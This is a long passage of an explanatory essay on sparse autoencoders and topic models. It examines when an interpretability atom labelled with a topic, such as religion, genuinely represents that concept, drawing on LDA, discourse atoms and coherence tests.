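# When a topic detector in a sparse dictionary counts as a concept

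## What a dictionary atom is and how it gets a label

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network used to break down the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. From many snapshots of that activity, it learns a dictionary of thousands or millions of elements and rebuilds each snapshot from a few of them. Researchers who study the mathematics of dictionary learning call these elements atoms, while those who study language models mostly call them features or latents.

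Many atoms fire mostly on texts about one subject, such as religion or finance. An atom that fires mostly on religious texts may show that the model has a concept of religion, but that conclusion depends on a label that a person or another language model wrote after looking at some examples.

### What an activation holds

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that many early studies used, the list has 512 numbers. A token's vector also depends on the surrounding text, because the model moves information between positions. The vector for "bank" is different after "river" than after "savings", and even the vector for "the" can contain some information about the paragraph's topic.

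In some parts of a model, each number in such a vector is the output of a single neuron. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that build large language models, at first took the obvious approach and tried to explain their models one neuron at a time. They made some progress, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of one neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

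The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in the activation vector. If religion has one pattern and French has another, the activation for a sermon in French is roughly the religion pattern times some strength, plus the French pattern times some strength, plus whatever else the activation represents.

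*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect by training a small network to compress five made-up features into two numbers. When the features were active nearly all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. These directions overlap, so the presence of one feature looks like a faint presence of its neighbours. The network can filter out most of this interference as long as few features occur at once. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so larger spaces have room for far more features.

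Superposition is still a hypothesis for full-size language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because neurons can mix unrelated things even when there are enough neurons to represent each one separately. They add that dictionary methods can find readable atoms where there is no superposition.

### How the autoencoder works

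Suppose that an activation really is a sum of a few directions from a large stock, and that nobody knows the stock. The SAE has to learn it from the activations alone. Its first layer, the encoder, takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for every atom:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W has one row of weights for each atom, b has one fixed offset for each atom, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. An atom fires when its strength is above zero. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each atom's direction d by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant vector c:

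x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared distance between x and x′ is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty adds up the strengths instead of counting the atoms that fire, because a count gives training no slope to follow. Designers also have to control the length of the directions. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening the directions to compensate, with no gain in sparsity. In the TopK variant, the encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied this variant to OpenAI's GPT-4.

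A case with two numbers and three atoms is small enough to work by hand. Let the three directions point 120 degrees apart:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the encoder uses the same three vectors as its weights, with no offsets, and λ is 0.1. The activation x = (2, 0) consists only of atom 1 at strength 2. Multiplying x by each row of weights gives 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to 0, so only atom 1 fires, at strength 2. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), so the reconstruction error is 0. The penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the loss is also 0.2.

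A mixture of atom 1 at strength 2 and atom 2 at strength 1 gives x = (1.5, 0.87). The encoder computes 1.5 for atom 1, 0 for atom 2 and −1.5 for atom 3. Atom 2 gets 0 even though it is in the mixture, because atom 1 points partly the other way and cancels it. The decoder returns (1.5, 0), the squared error is about 0.75, and the loss rises to about 0.9. So three directions can share two dimensions well when they occur one at a time, but they interfere when they occur together. Single neurons are also misleading in this example, because the first number of the vector is −0.5 for both atom 2 and atom 3, and somebody who watched only that number could not tell them apart.

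Real dictionaries work the same way on a much larger scale. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use 32 times as many atoms as the activation has numbers, or 73,728 atoms for Google's Gemma-2-2B. The dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 has 16 million. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million atoms on one layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In each, fewer than 300 atoms fired on each token on average, and the sums accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Roughly 65% of the atoms in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

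The training loss has no term for meaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not the recovery of any particular structure in the model. The design of the encoder also limits what an atom can pick out. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that an atom in a ReLU dictionary fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary in activation space. If no flat boundary separates a concept's cases from the rest, as can happen with days of the week arranged in a circle, the concept will not get a clean ReLU atom. TopK is based on the assumption that each concept occupies its own angular sector, and it has trouble with concepts that need more dimensions than k allows.

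The usual vocabulary makes all this easy to forget. Templeton and colleagues use "features" both for the meaningful concepts that a network represents and for the units of their SAE. The claim that the units are the concepts needs an argument, and calling the units "atoms" doesn't assume it.

### From atom to label

After training, an atom has only a direction and a serial number, such as 34M/31164353 in the largest Claude dictionary. To find out what an atom responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record the atom's strength on every token, and read the passages where it is strongest. They label the atom with whatever those passages have in common. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 texts for each atom they discuss. For 34M/31164353, the passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

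Some lists of examples are harder to label. Atom 1M/3, from the smallest of the three dictionaries, fires on passages about a bridge that nearly every train line has to cross, the underwater tunnel between Oakland and San Francisco, and an aqueduct on the way to Wrexham. Its label is "transit infrastructure", but two of the displayed passages contain the phrase "choke point", so a reader might have chosen "bottlenecks" instead. Templeton and colleagues treat the examples as suggesting an interpretation that further work has to establish.

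Nobody can read top-20 lists for millions of atoms, so language models now write most labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label atoms in dictionaries trained on small Pythia models. They list the labels for one dictionary's first five atoms, which are in arbitrary order. One label is "legal terms and court case references", and another covers words beginning with "w". A third, messier label describes an atom that fires on the number 5 and more weakly on personal names and some nouns.

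Labelling methods differ in which examples they give the labelling model. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, provide the five texts that activate the atom most strongly and randomly chosen texts that do not activate it. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses ten random phrases that activate the atom and ten that do not, so the examples include ordinary activations as well as extreme ones. Many pipelines then score the label by how well a language model can use it to predict when the atom activates. The label is still a guess. Lamsiyah and colleagues call a description of an atom a hypothesis about its behaviour, and they rank a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence.

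### Dictionaries of tokens and dictionaries of documents

The examples so far come mostly from dictionaries of token activations, where the SAE processes one token's vector at a time. An atom in such a dictionary can respond to a letter, a word, a piece of grammar or the general meaning of the whole passage. To describe a document with these atoms, researchers have to combine each atom's firings across tokens. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses each atom's highest strength anywhere in the text.

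Other dictionaries are trained on whole documents. An embedding model turns each text into a single vector, and the SAE learns to rebuild those vectors. O'Neill and colleagues did this for about 425,000 abstracts of astrophysics and computer science papers, with dictionaries of 3,072 to 9,216 atoms. A single vector for a whole abstract can hold little detail about the grammar of any one sentence, so these atoms are closer to topics (roughly, patterns of words that tend to occur together in documents) even before they are labelled. The labelling procedure also favours topics, since O'Neill and colleagues ask the labelling model to identify topics that the activating abstracts share and the others lack. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, also train on document embeddings and call the results "topic atoms".

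Even so, some atoms in document dictionaries represent ways of writing rather than subjects. O'Neill and colleagues report atoms for humorous writing and for critiques of scientific theories, either of which could turn up in a paper on almost anything.

### Three atoms and three readings

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a typical atom with a topic. The atom comes from a model that sorts news articles by topic, and it fires on tokens related to sports statistics. It might have to do with sport, or equally with the way sports pages set numbers beside names.

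Suppose a dictionary of token activations contains three atoms labelled "religion", "French" and "finance". The top passages for "French" are all in French, and those for "finance" are market reports and company accounts. The top passages for "religion" are a sermon on forgiveness, a parish newsletter, a homily from a church website and similar texts. At least three accounts of the "religion" atom fit these passages, even though its label seems obvious.

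If the atom responds to the subject of religion, it should fire on a plain description of fasting during Ramadan that contains no word from the parish newsletter.

The cue-word reading, which is more modest, is that the atom responds to surface words that usually accompany the subject, such as "church" and "prayer". It would then fire on a notice that the church hall is free for yoga and miss the description of Ramadan.

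The atom could also be responding to the style or source of the texts. Sermons address listeners directly, repeat themselves and urge people to do better. An atom that tracked this style would fire on a secular graduation speech but not on an encyclopedia entry about the Reformation.

The texts at the top of the list are not enough to distinguish these readings, because a sermon is about religion, uses religious words and sounds like a sermon. Comparing them with randomly chosen texts hardly helps, since a recipe or a football report usually lacks all three features. On every reading, the atom is a topic detector, meaning that it fires mostly on texts about one subject, whatever the reason.

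When does a topic detector represent a concept, and when does it only track the words, style or sources associated with that topic?

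## What a topic is, and the argument that sparse autoencoders find topics

In statistics, a topic is a probability distribution over the words in a vocabulary, with high probabilities for a few words and probabilities close to zero for most. The definition comes from topic models, which find recurring themes in large collections of text without human labels, and it doesn't refer to concepts or meanings.

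Girrbach and Akata argue that an SAE is a topic model, and that its atoms are therefore thematic components of texts. If so, we should expect an SAE to learn topic detectors, and a "religion" atom is no more a concept than a topic whose top words include "church" and "prayer". The mathematical part of their argument is weaker than the experimental part.

### How latent Dirichlet allocation works

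David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published the best-known topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), in 2003. LDA describes an imaginary procedure for writing documents. The number of topics is fixed in advance, say at 50, and each document then comes about as follows:

1. Draw the document's topic mix, θ, which is a set of proportions that add up to 1. The draw comes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose settings control whether most documents have one dominant topic or an even blend.
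2. Draw the number of words, N.
3. For each of the N positions, draw one topic according to the mix, and then draw one word according to that topic's probabilities.

Take a vocabulary of three words, with two topics:

| | prayer | trust | loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Topic B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Suppose the first step makes a document three-quarters topic A and one-quarter topic B. The chance that any word is "prayer" is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.225 each for "trust" and "loan". A 40-word document would contain "prayer" about 22 times and "trust" and "loan" about 9 times each, in no particular order.

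Nobody writes like this, but the procedure is useful in reverse. A fitting algorithm starts with the word counts of real documents and looks for topics and mixes that would have made those counts probable. It can also estimate which topic each word came from. In the document above, each "trust" came from topic A with probability 0.15/0.225, or two-thirds. If the mix had been one-quarter A and three-quarters B, the probability would have been about 18%. The same word can therefore belong to different topics in different documents, depending on the words around it.

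A reader would call topic A "religion" and topic B "finance", but the model contains no such names. Blei, Ng and Jordan wrote in a footnote that they chose the word "topic" for its intuitive appeal, and that they made no claims about what topics are beyond their use in representing distributions over words.

LDA also ignores word order. Shuffling the words of a sermon would change neither its word counts nor its topic mix. An LDA topic therefore responds to cue words by construction, though it can include far more of them than a person would think to list. If enough documents mention "fasting" alongside "prayer", both words get a high probability in the same topic. The topic will then detect a plain description of Ramadan through the cue word "fasting", even if the description contains no word from a parish newsletter. Stylistic words can enter a topic in the same way. If "brethren" and "beseech"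 occur mostly in sermons, they will also get a high probability in the topic that contains "prayer", and the fitted probabilities do not distinguish words about the subject from words typical of the genre.

### Atoms of discourse

The link between topics and dictionaries is older than SAEs for language models. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector and give similar vectors to words with similar neighbours in text. A word with several meanings still gets only one vector, so a single list of 300 numbers has to represent "tie" as a piece of clothing, a drawn match and the act of fastening something.

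Arora and colleagues proved, under a simplified model of how text arises, that such a vector is roughly an average of the vectors its separate senses would have had, weighted by how often each sense appears in the text. If "tie" meant clothing 60% of the time and a match 40% of the time, its vector would be roughly 0.6 times a clothing vector plus 0.4 times a sports vector. To test this on words whose senses were known, they picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with one made-up word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a new vector for the made-up word. With ten such pairs, the trained vector and the predicted average had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

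Knowing that the vector for "tie" is a sum is not enough to identify its parts, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the same total. Arora and colleagues solved this by making all words share one small stock of parts. They looked for about 2,000 directions such that every word's vector was close to a weighted sum of at most five of them, and chose the directions and weights to minimise the squared error. This method, called sparse coding, reconstructs vectors in the same way as a TopK autoencoder, with a hard limit on the number of active atoms, but it searches for each word's weights directly instead of using an encoder.

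They called the resulting directions atoms of discourse. The five atoms for "tie" had these words among their nearest neighbours:

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, league
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- cables, wiring, electrical
- operatic, soprano, baritone

The opera atom is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues note that the last one or two atoms for a word are often wrong. They also discarded about 100 atoms that had no close neighbours or were used for too many words to be meaningful. When they repeated the procedure from different random starting points, a large share of the remaining atoms came back almost unchanged.

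They then tested the senses with a test like a police line-up. An algorithm received a word and 20 candidate senses, each described by eight related words, and had to pick the word's true senses. When it picked four, 65% of its picks were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about as well.

These atoms separate the senses of "tie" by subject area, which is coarser than meaning. The first atom's neighbours are names of garments, and nothing about the atom singles out neckties. Arora and colleagues say that 2,000 atoms are too few to stand for word senses, since ordinary dictionaries distinguish far more, and for the line-up they had to combine each atom with the word's own vector. They also find the resemblance to topic models unsurprising. In the model of text behind their proof, a writer's subject drifts slowly through the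 embedding space, and at each moment the writer is most likely to use words whose vectors lie nearby. Word embeddings encode which words occur together, so a sparse dictionary of word embeddings consists of groups of words that occur together.

Social scientists have since used the method as a topic model. Arseniev-Koehler, Cochran and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating topic modeling and word embedding to characterize violent deaths*, applied it to a US government database of 307,249 violent deaths, in which public health workers summarise police and coroners' reports. They trained word embeddings on these summaries and chose a dictionary of 225 atoms to balance how well each topic's words fit together, how much the topics differ, and how much of the embedding space they account for. They read the 25 terms nearest each atom and gave it the label that seemed to fit.

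Many of the 225 atoms represent subjects in the ordinary sense, such as rifles and shotguns, or sedatives and pain medication. But one, labelled "causal language", has "sparked", "preceded", "triggered" and "prompted" among its nearest terms. It can appear in a report on any kind of death, because it reflects how officials connect events in a narrative. Another, labelled "everything seemed fine", has "fell asleep", "ran errands" and "ate breakfast", and arguably represents a stock scene from such narratives.

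The database records each victim's sex, so Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues could compare the topics with outside information. They measured how close each topic lay to female or male words in the embedding space, and found a rank correlation of 0.69 between this and how often the topic occurred in reports about women versus men. The topic on sedatives and pain medication was the most feminine, and its odds of appearing were about 2.5 times as high for female victims as for male ones, after adjustment for age, race, manner of death and other factors. This is good evidence that the topics follow real differences between the reports. It does not show whether a topic follows the event or the vocabulary officials use for it, because both differ between reports about women and reports about men.

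### From a topic model to the SAE loss

Girrbach and Akata keep LDA's structure but replace the document's words with its embedding vector, x. Their continuous topic model generates x as follows:

1. Draw a topic mix θ from a Dirichlet distribution, as in LDA.
2. Draw a number of contributions, which is ρ on average.
3. For each contribution, draw a topic according to the mix, then a direction close to that topic's typical direction, and then a positive strength. Multiply the direction by the strength.
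4. Add up all the contributions and some random noise.

Contributions in the new model play the role that words play in LDA. In LDA, a document's expected word counts are a blend of its topics' word probabilities, in proportion to θ, while in the new model the expected embedding is a blend of topic directions, also in proportion to θ. But a topic in the new model is only a direction and has no distribution over words.

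To get from this model to the SAE loss, Girrbach and Akata need three assumptions:

- **A1:** there are very many contributions and each is very small.
- **A2:** every contribution from a topic points exactly along that topic's direction.
- **A3:** once the mix θ is given, the total strengths of the different topics are independent of one another.

The strengths come from a gamma distribution, a distribution over positive numbers with two settings, a shape and a rate β. The average strength is the shape divided by the rate. Under A1, the number of contributions ρ grows without limit and the shape shrinks towards zero, while their product approaches a fixed number κ. With β = 1, for example, 5 contributions of average strength 1 and 500 contributions of average strength 0.01 both add up to 5 on average. A few large contributions make the possible embeddings form separate clumps, while many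 small ones spread them into smooth clouds, which suit the squared error in the SAE loss better.

In this limit, the total strength of topic k follows a gamma distribution with shape κθₖ and rate β. The total over all topics, s, follows one with shape κ and the same rate. Girrbach and Akata then take κ to be large, so that each topic's actual share of the total is close to its planned share θₖ. Writing zₖ for sθₖ, the strength of topic k in this document, and dₖ for its direction, they get:

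x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + noise

Apart from a constant vector, this is the SAE's decoder. It remains to find the strengths, given x. Girrbach and Akata look for the most probable values, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. Finding them means minimising the negative logarithm of the probability:

‖x − x′‖²/2σ² + βs + (1 − κ) log s + Σ(1 − αₖ) log θₖ

Here x′ is the reconstruction, σ² is the size of the noise, and the αₖ are the settings of the Dirichlet distribution. The squared error comes from the noise, the two terms with s come from the gamma distribution of the total strength, and the last term comes from the Dirichlet distribution of the mix. The settings κ and αₖ are free to choose. If all of them equal 1, both logarithms disappear. Since the proportions in θ add up to 1, s is just the sum of all the strengths, which leaves:

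‖x − x′‖²/2σ² + β(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the usual SAE loss of squared error plus sparsity penalty, with λ = 2σ²β.

The step in the derivation that replaces actual topic shares with planned ones requires κ to be large, but a later step sets κ to 1. In documents with two topics and a planned mix of half and half, each topic's actual share is usually within about 5 percentage points of 50% when κ is 100. When κ is 1, one of the two topics takes more than 90% of the total strength in about 41% of documents. The planned mix is then a poor guide to the actual shares in any particular document, so the replacement is no longer justified.

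TopK dictionaries need a separate argument because they have no penalty on strengths. Girrbach and Akata go back to a finite number of contributions here, so that a topic can be completely absent from a document. Finding the most probable set of topics exactly would require trying every combination, which is impossible with thousands of atoms, so they treat the TopK encoder as a shortcut that picks k topics and gives the rest a strength of zero.

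Even for the ordinary loss, a trained encoder does not always find the MAP estimate, which is the set of strengths that minimises the loss for a given document. In the example with three atoms at 120 degrees, the encoder assigned strengths of 1.5 and 0 to a mixture of atoms 1 and 2, with a loss of about 0.9. The correct strengths of 2 and 1 would have rebuilt the vector perfectly, with a loss of only 0.3. Girrbach and Akata derive the loss, so treating the strengths from an actual SAE as a document's topic weights requires a further assumption.

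### The same loss without topics

The same formula has a much shorter derivation. Suppose that a vector is a sum of directions with non-negative strengths, plus Gaussian noise, and that each strength follows an exponential distribution, which makes small values more common than large ones. The negative logarithm of the noise distribution is a squared error, and that of the exponential distribution is the strength times a constant. Adding them up gives the SAE loss. This model is non-negative sparse coding, and it involves no documents, words or topics.

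People have used sparse coding on data that has no topics. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied a version of it, which also allowed negative strengths, to small patches of nature photographs, and their atoms were short edges at various angles. In a case closer to this one, Cunningham and colleagues used this kind of loss and found an atom that responds to words beginning with "w".

The derivation gives anyone who accepts the continuous topic model a reason to minimise the SAE loss, but it does not show that whatever minimises the loss is a topic. In the mathematics, a "topic" is just a direction with a non-negative strength, which could equally describe edges in a photograph. Whether the directions are themes depends on the input vectors. Arora and colleagues got groups of related words because word embeddings are built from which words appear near each other. A document embedding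 probably also reflects the document's subject strongly, but Girrbach and Akata point out that it carries sentiment, length and style too, and that an SAE may pick these up alongside the themes. The vector of a single token in the middle of a language model also carries grammar and spelling, and their argument about documents does not cover such vectors.

The independence assumption also fits real subjects poorly, since texts about religion are more likely than others to discuss morality or charity. A3 and the Dirichlet distribution do not allow for subjects that tend to occur together. Girrbach and Akata see this as a limit of the derivation and suggest that newer SAEs with nested or hierarchical dictionaries could relax the assumption.

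They also conclude that atoms are thematic components "rather than steerable directions". The derivation doesn't support the second half of this conclusion, because the continuous topic model describes how an embedding might arise, not what a language model would do if someone changed one of its activations.

### Testing atoms as topics

The experiments give the claim more support. Girrbach and Akata trained dictionaries of 3,072 atoms on document embeddings from each of five collections: newsgroup posts, IMDB film reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews, Daily Mail articles and tweets. Because an atom has no word list of its own, they fitted a distribution over 5,000 common words for each one. They chose these distributions so that the atoms active on a document, together with a background of generally frequent words, would make the document's words probable. They then grouped atoms with similar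 words into 50 topics and compared these with the topics of eight other neural models.

The main test was word intrusion. A judge sees five of the top 20 words from a topic, along with one word from a different topic, and has to find the intruder. If the five words belong together, the sixth should stand out. A random guess is right 16.7% of the time. The judge, Microsoft's language model Phi-4, found the intruder in 54.3% of trials with the SAE topics, against 44.6% for the next best model on average, TSCTM, which was designed for short texts.

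The average hides some differences between the collections. The table gives the percentage of intruders found with 50 topics, for the SAE topics, TSCTM and CombinedTM, a model that combines document embeddings with word counts:

| Collection | SAE topics | TSCTM | CombinedTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups | 49.2 | 37.2 | 45.6 |
| IMDB | 51.0 | 35.6 | 37.9 |
| Yelp | 48.8 | 48.6 | 49.4 |
| Daily Mail | 67.2 | 57.3 | 54.8 |
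| Tweets | 55.4 | 44.4 | 16.8 |
| Average | 54.3 | 44.6 | 40.9 |

On Yelp, all three models scored about the same. On tweets, CombinedTM did no better than guessing, so its overall average is a poor measure of how it performs when it works. Without the tweets, it averaged 46.9%, still clearly below the SAE topics' 54.0%. The SAE topics also kept their lead at 500 topics, averaging 40.5% against 31.8% for the best of the other models. On newsgroup posts, though, CombinedTM was ahead with 200 or more topics.

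These scores are for groups of atoms, and the grouping probably raises them. Girrbach and Akata averaged the word vectors for each atom's most probable words and grouped atoms with similar averages, so the words in a merged topic came from atoms already matched by word similarity. We can't tell from the 54.3% how often a single atom out of the 3,072 would have a coherent word list.

A topic with a coherent list may still not fit the documents it is assigned to. Girrbach and Akata tested this by taking one active and one inactive topic for each document and having Phi-4 rate whether each was relevant. Across all numbers of topics, Phi-4 rated the active SAE topics relevant only 38.3% of the time, compared with 29.0% for the best of the other models. These rates may be low partly because some topics are too broad to recognise in a particular text.

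Images let us check directly whether the components are thematic. Girrbach and Akata merged the atoms of an image dictionary into 100 topics, then had a language model divide these into concrete topics, which concern visible objects, and abstract ones, which concern mood, perspective, geometry or layout. They analysed only the concrete topics, which is sensible for a study of what a dataset contains. But they would not have had to remove the topics for perspective and layout if all atoms were thematic components in the usual sense.

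### Atoms as ingredients of topics

Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, instead treat atoms as units smaller than topics. They took a dictionary of about 16,000 atoms, trained on token activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, and counted how many tokens in each document activated each atom above the 80th percentile of its usual nonzero activations. They used these counts in place of word counts in LDA and two newer topic models, and called the results mechanistic topic models. Each topic is then a distribution over atoms, and a person interprets it by reading the atoms' labels.

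This assumes much less than the claim that atoms are topics. An atom only has to carry some information about a document, as a word does, and the topic model looks for the patterns. Zheng and colleagues also used a language model to remove atoms that seemed spurious or irrelevant to topics, such as those for low-level grammar. They would not need this filter if the dictionary consisted of thematic components.

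They compared their models with word-based ones on eight collections, including summaries of US bills, Wikipedia articles, poems and short Reddit comments. GPT-4.1 read each document with the topics that two models assigned to it, and chose the set that captured the document better. A mechanistic model ranked first in 14 of 16 settings, and the advantage was largest for stories, poems and Reddit comments. In a separate study on two of the collections, 68 people ranked the models, and their rankings had correlations of 0.76 to 0.95 with GPT-4.1's.

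The judges, however, compared labels with lists of keywords, and a label such as "references to government policies and legal regulations" can sound more apt even if the underlying patterns are the same. Zheng and colleagues therefore checked whether the topics themselves differed. On the bills and on Wikipedia, over 70% of the topics from LDA with atoms had a correlation of at least 0.5 across documents with a topic from ordinary LDA. These topics are largely the old ones with better descriptions. On poems and Reddit comments, nearly all the correlations were below 0.5, so using atoms did reveal different patterns there. Newsgroup posts fell in between, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that the new topics there capture stylistic qualities such as argumentation, so part of what atoms add to words may be information about style.

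Word-based topics already worked reasonably well in Zheng and colleagues' tests. When they ran ordinary LDA with 100 topics on five collections, GPT-4.1 found the intruder in 61% to 79% of trials. Using atoms in place of words raised this to between 78% and 85%. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) give a less favorable account of LDA in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, where they used discourse atoms to map public debate about AI in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets. One reason they give for the choice is that LDA typically loses coherence at 10 to 20 topics, whereas discourse atoms can go up to 100 or 200.

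Joh and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Top Words*, distinguish between using an atom to help group documents and using it to help describe what the documents in a group have in common. They trained TopK dictionaries on document embeddings from three collections that people had sorted into categories: newsgroup posts, abstracts of scientific papers, and Reuters newswire stories. They then ran LDA with atoms in place of words and compared its topics with the human categories using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of assignments that are correct with the share of true cases found. On the newsgroup posts, LDA scored 0.37 with words and 0.68 with atoms, while the best of the other models scored 0.58. On the Reuters stories, LDA scored slightly lower with atoms (0.32) than with words (0.34).

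Joh and Yu then kept only the atoms with reliable labels, meaning labels from which a language model could predict fairly well where the atom fires. This generally worsened the match with the human categories, and stricter filtering worsened it more. Settings that produced more atoms with reliable labels were also not the best for sorting documents. In one comparison on the newsgroup posts, letting each document activate 32 atoms instead of 8 lowered the share of atoms with reliable labels from 35% to 14% but raised the F1 score from 0.56 to 0.66.

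Their own model, MonoTM, deals with this by using two sets of atoms. It works out each document's topic mix from all the atoms, including those nobody can name, and then describes the topics using only atoms with reliable labels.

Joh and Yu examined the atoms that lacked reliable labels but were strongly associated with some topic. For Reuters, 70.7% of these atoms had labels that indicated format, register or numbers, and only 6.3% had labels that indicated a subject. For the scientific abstracts, 88.5% had labels that indicated a subject. The figures are rough, since they come from keywords in labels that had failed the reliability check. The Reuters result is still plausible, because Reuters reports on company earnings give profits per share in a clipped format of abbreviations and figures. An atom for that format would pick out the earnings category about as well as an atom for earnings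 would, and anybody who looked only at which stories activated the format atom would call it a finance atom.

MonoTM also shows that the same topic can be given quite different names. Joh and Yu kept the documents and their topic weights fixed and described the same topics in several ways. For the topic that best matched a newsgroup on miscellaneous politics, the most typical words led to the name "gun rights", while the atoms with reliable labels led to "American culture wars". For a topic on crude oil in the Reuters stories, a language model that read sample documents produced "Ecuador oil crisis", while MonoTM produced "OPEC oil market".

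### From a good word list to a measured concept

Topic modellers ran into these problems long before SAEs. For several years they judged a model mainly by how well it predicted the words of unseen documents. Jonathan Chang and colleagues questioned this in their 2009 paper *Reading Tea Leaves*. They invented the word intrusion test and gave it to people, and also asked them to find the odd topic out among several that a model might have assigned to a document. They found that models which predicted unseen text better could have topics that made less sense to readers. Joh and Yu's results follow the same pattern, since the atoms that best sort documents are not the easiest to name. Any regularity in the text can improve a model's performance, including ones that no reader would think of as a subject.

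Asking people is slow and expensive, so researchers looked for scores that a computer could calculate. The most common ones measure how often a topic's top words occur together in some large body of text. One of them, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), is easy to work out by hand:

NPMI = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

Suppose "church" and "prayer" each occur in 1% of passages, and both occur in 0.5%. If they were unrelated, both would occur in only 0.01% of passages, so they occur together 50 times as often as chance predicts. The formula gives log 50 / −log 0.005, or about 0.74, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the words always occur together. A topic's coherence is the average of this score over pairs of its top words.

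Alexander Hoyle and colleagues tested such scores against human judgement in a 2021 paper subtitled *The Incoherence of Coherence*. Researchers had developed the scores for older models such as LDA, then used them as evidence that newer neural models were better, without checking whether people agreed. Hoyle and colleagues compared one classical and two neural models on two collections, using the automatic scores, human ratings and human intrusion tests. In some cases, the automatic scores ranked one model above the others when the human results did not.

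Coherence scores also cannot separate a subject from its usual words, even when people and computers agree. "Church" and "prayer" score highly because they appear together, and so would "dearly" and "beloved", which belong to the style of a wedding service. Word intrusion has the same limitation because the judge sees no documents. Spotting "mortgage" among five religious words shows that the other five go together, but not whether the topic turns up in a text about religion that avoids those words. Using a language model as the judge is cheaper, but the test still measures the same thing.

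Political scientists have a practical reason to care about this, because they often use topics as measurements. In *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement* (2022), Luwei Ying, Jacob Montgomery and Brandon Stewart argued that this use needs its own evidence. For example, if a topic labelled "immigration" takes up 8% of one senator's posts and 2% of another's, researchers need more evidence before concluding that the first senator talks about immigration four times as much. They reviewed how researchers in their field checked their topics and found that thorough validation had become rarer, or at least that papers seldom reported it. They refined Chang's tests for crowd workers and added new ones in which workers match a researcher's labels with documents. They tried the tests on Facebook posts by US senators.

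Matching labels with documents is a stronger test than word intrusion, because it can expose a topic whose word list suggests immigration but whose documents are about something else. The result still depends on which documents the workers see. Sermons and parish newsletters would fit the label "religion" even if the topic responded only to the word "church".

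## What would make an atom a concept

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) defines a concept as "the label of a set of things that have something in common". By this definition, nearly every atom stands for some concept, because texts that contain church vocabulary have something in common, just as texts about religion do. It is harder to tell whether an atom stands for the concept named in its label.

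An atom labelled "religion" stands for the concept of religion to the extent that it meets six criteria. It should fire only on religious passages, and on most of them. It should keep firing when the wording changes, and not fire on things that merely accompany religion. The model should use it when processing religious text. Finally, firing on a recipe should count as a mistake about the recipe's subject.

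### Precision and recall

An atom's precision is the share of its firings that fit its label. If a "religion" atom fires on 400 passages and 360 of them are about religion, its precision is 90%, which most people would accept. Cunningham and colleagues found an atom that fires on the number 5 and, more weakly, on personal names and some nouns. It would probably not be precise enough for the label "the number 5". Its strongest firings could still all be fives, so a list of top examples can make an atom look much more precise than it is.

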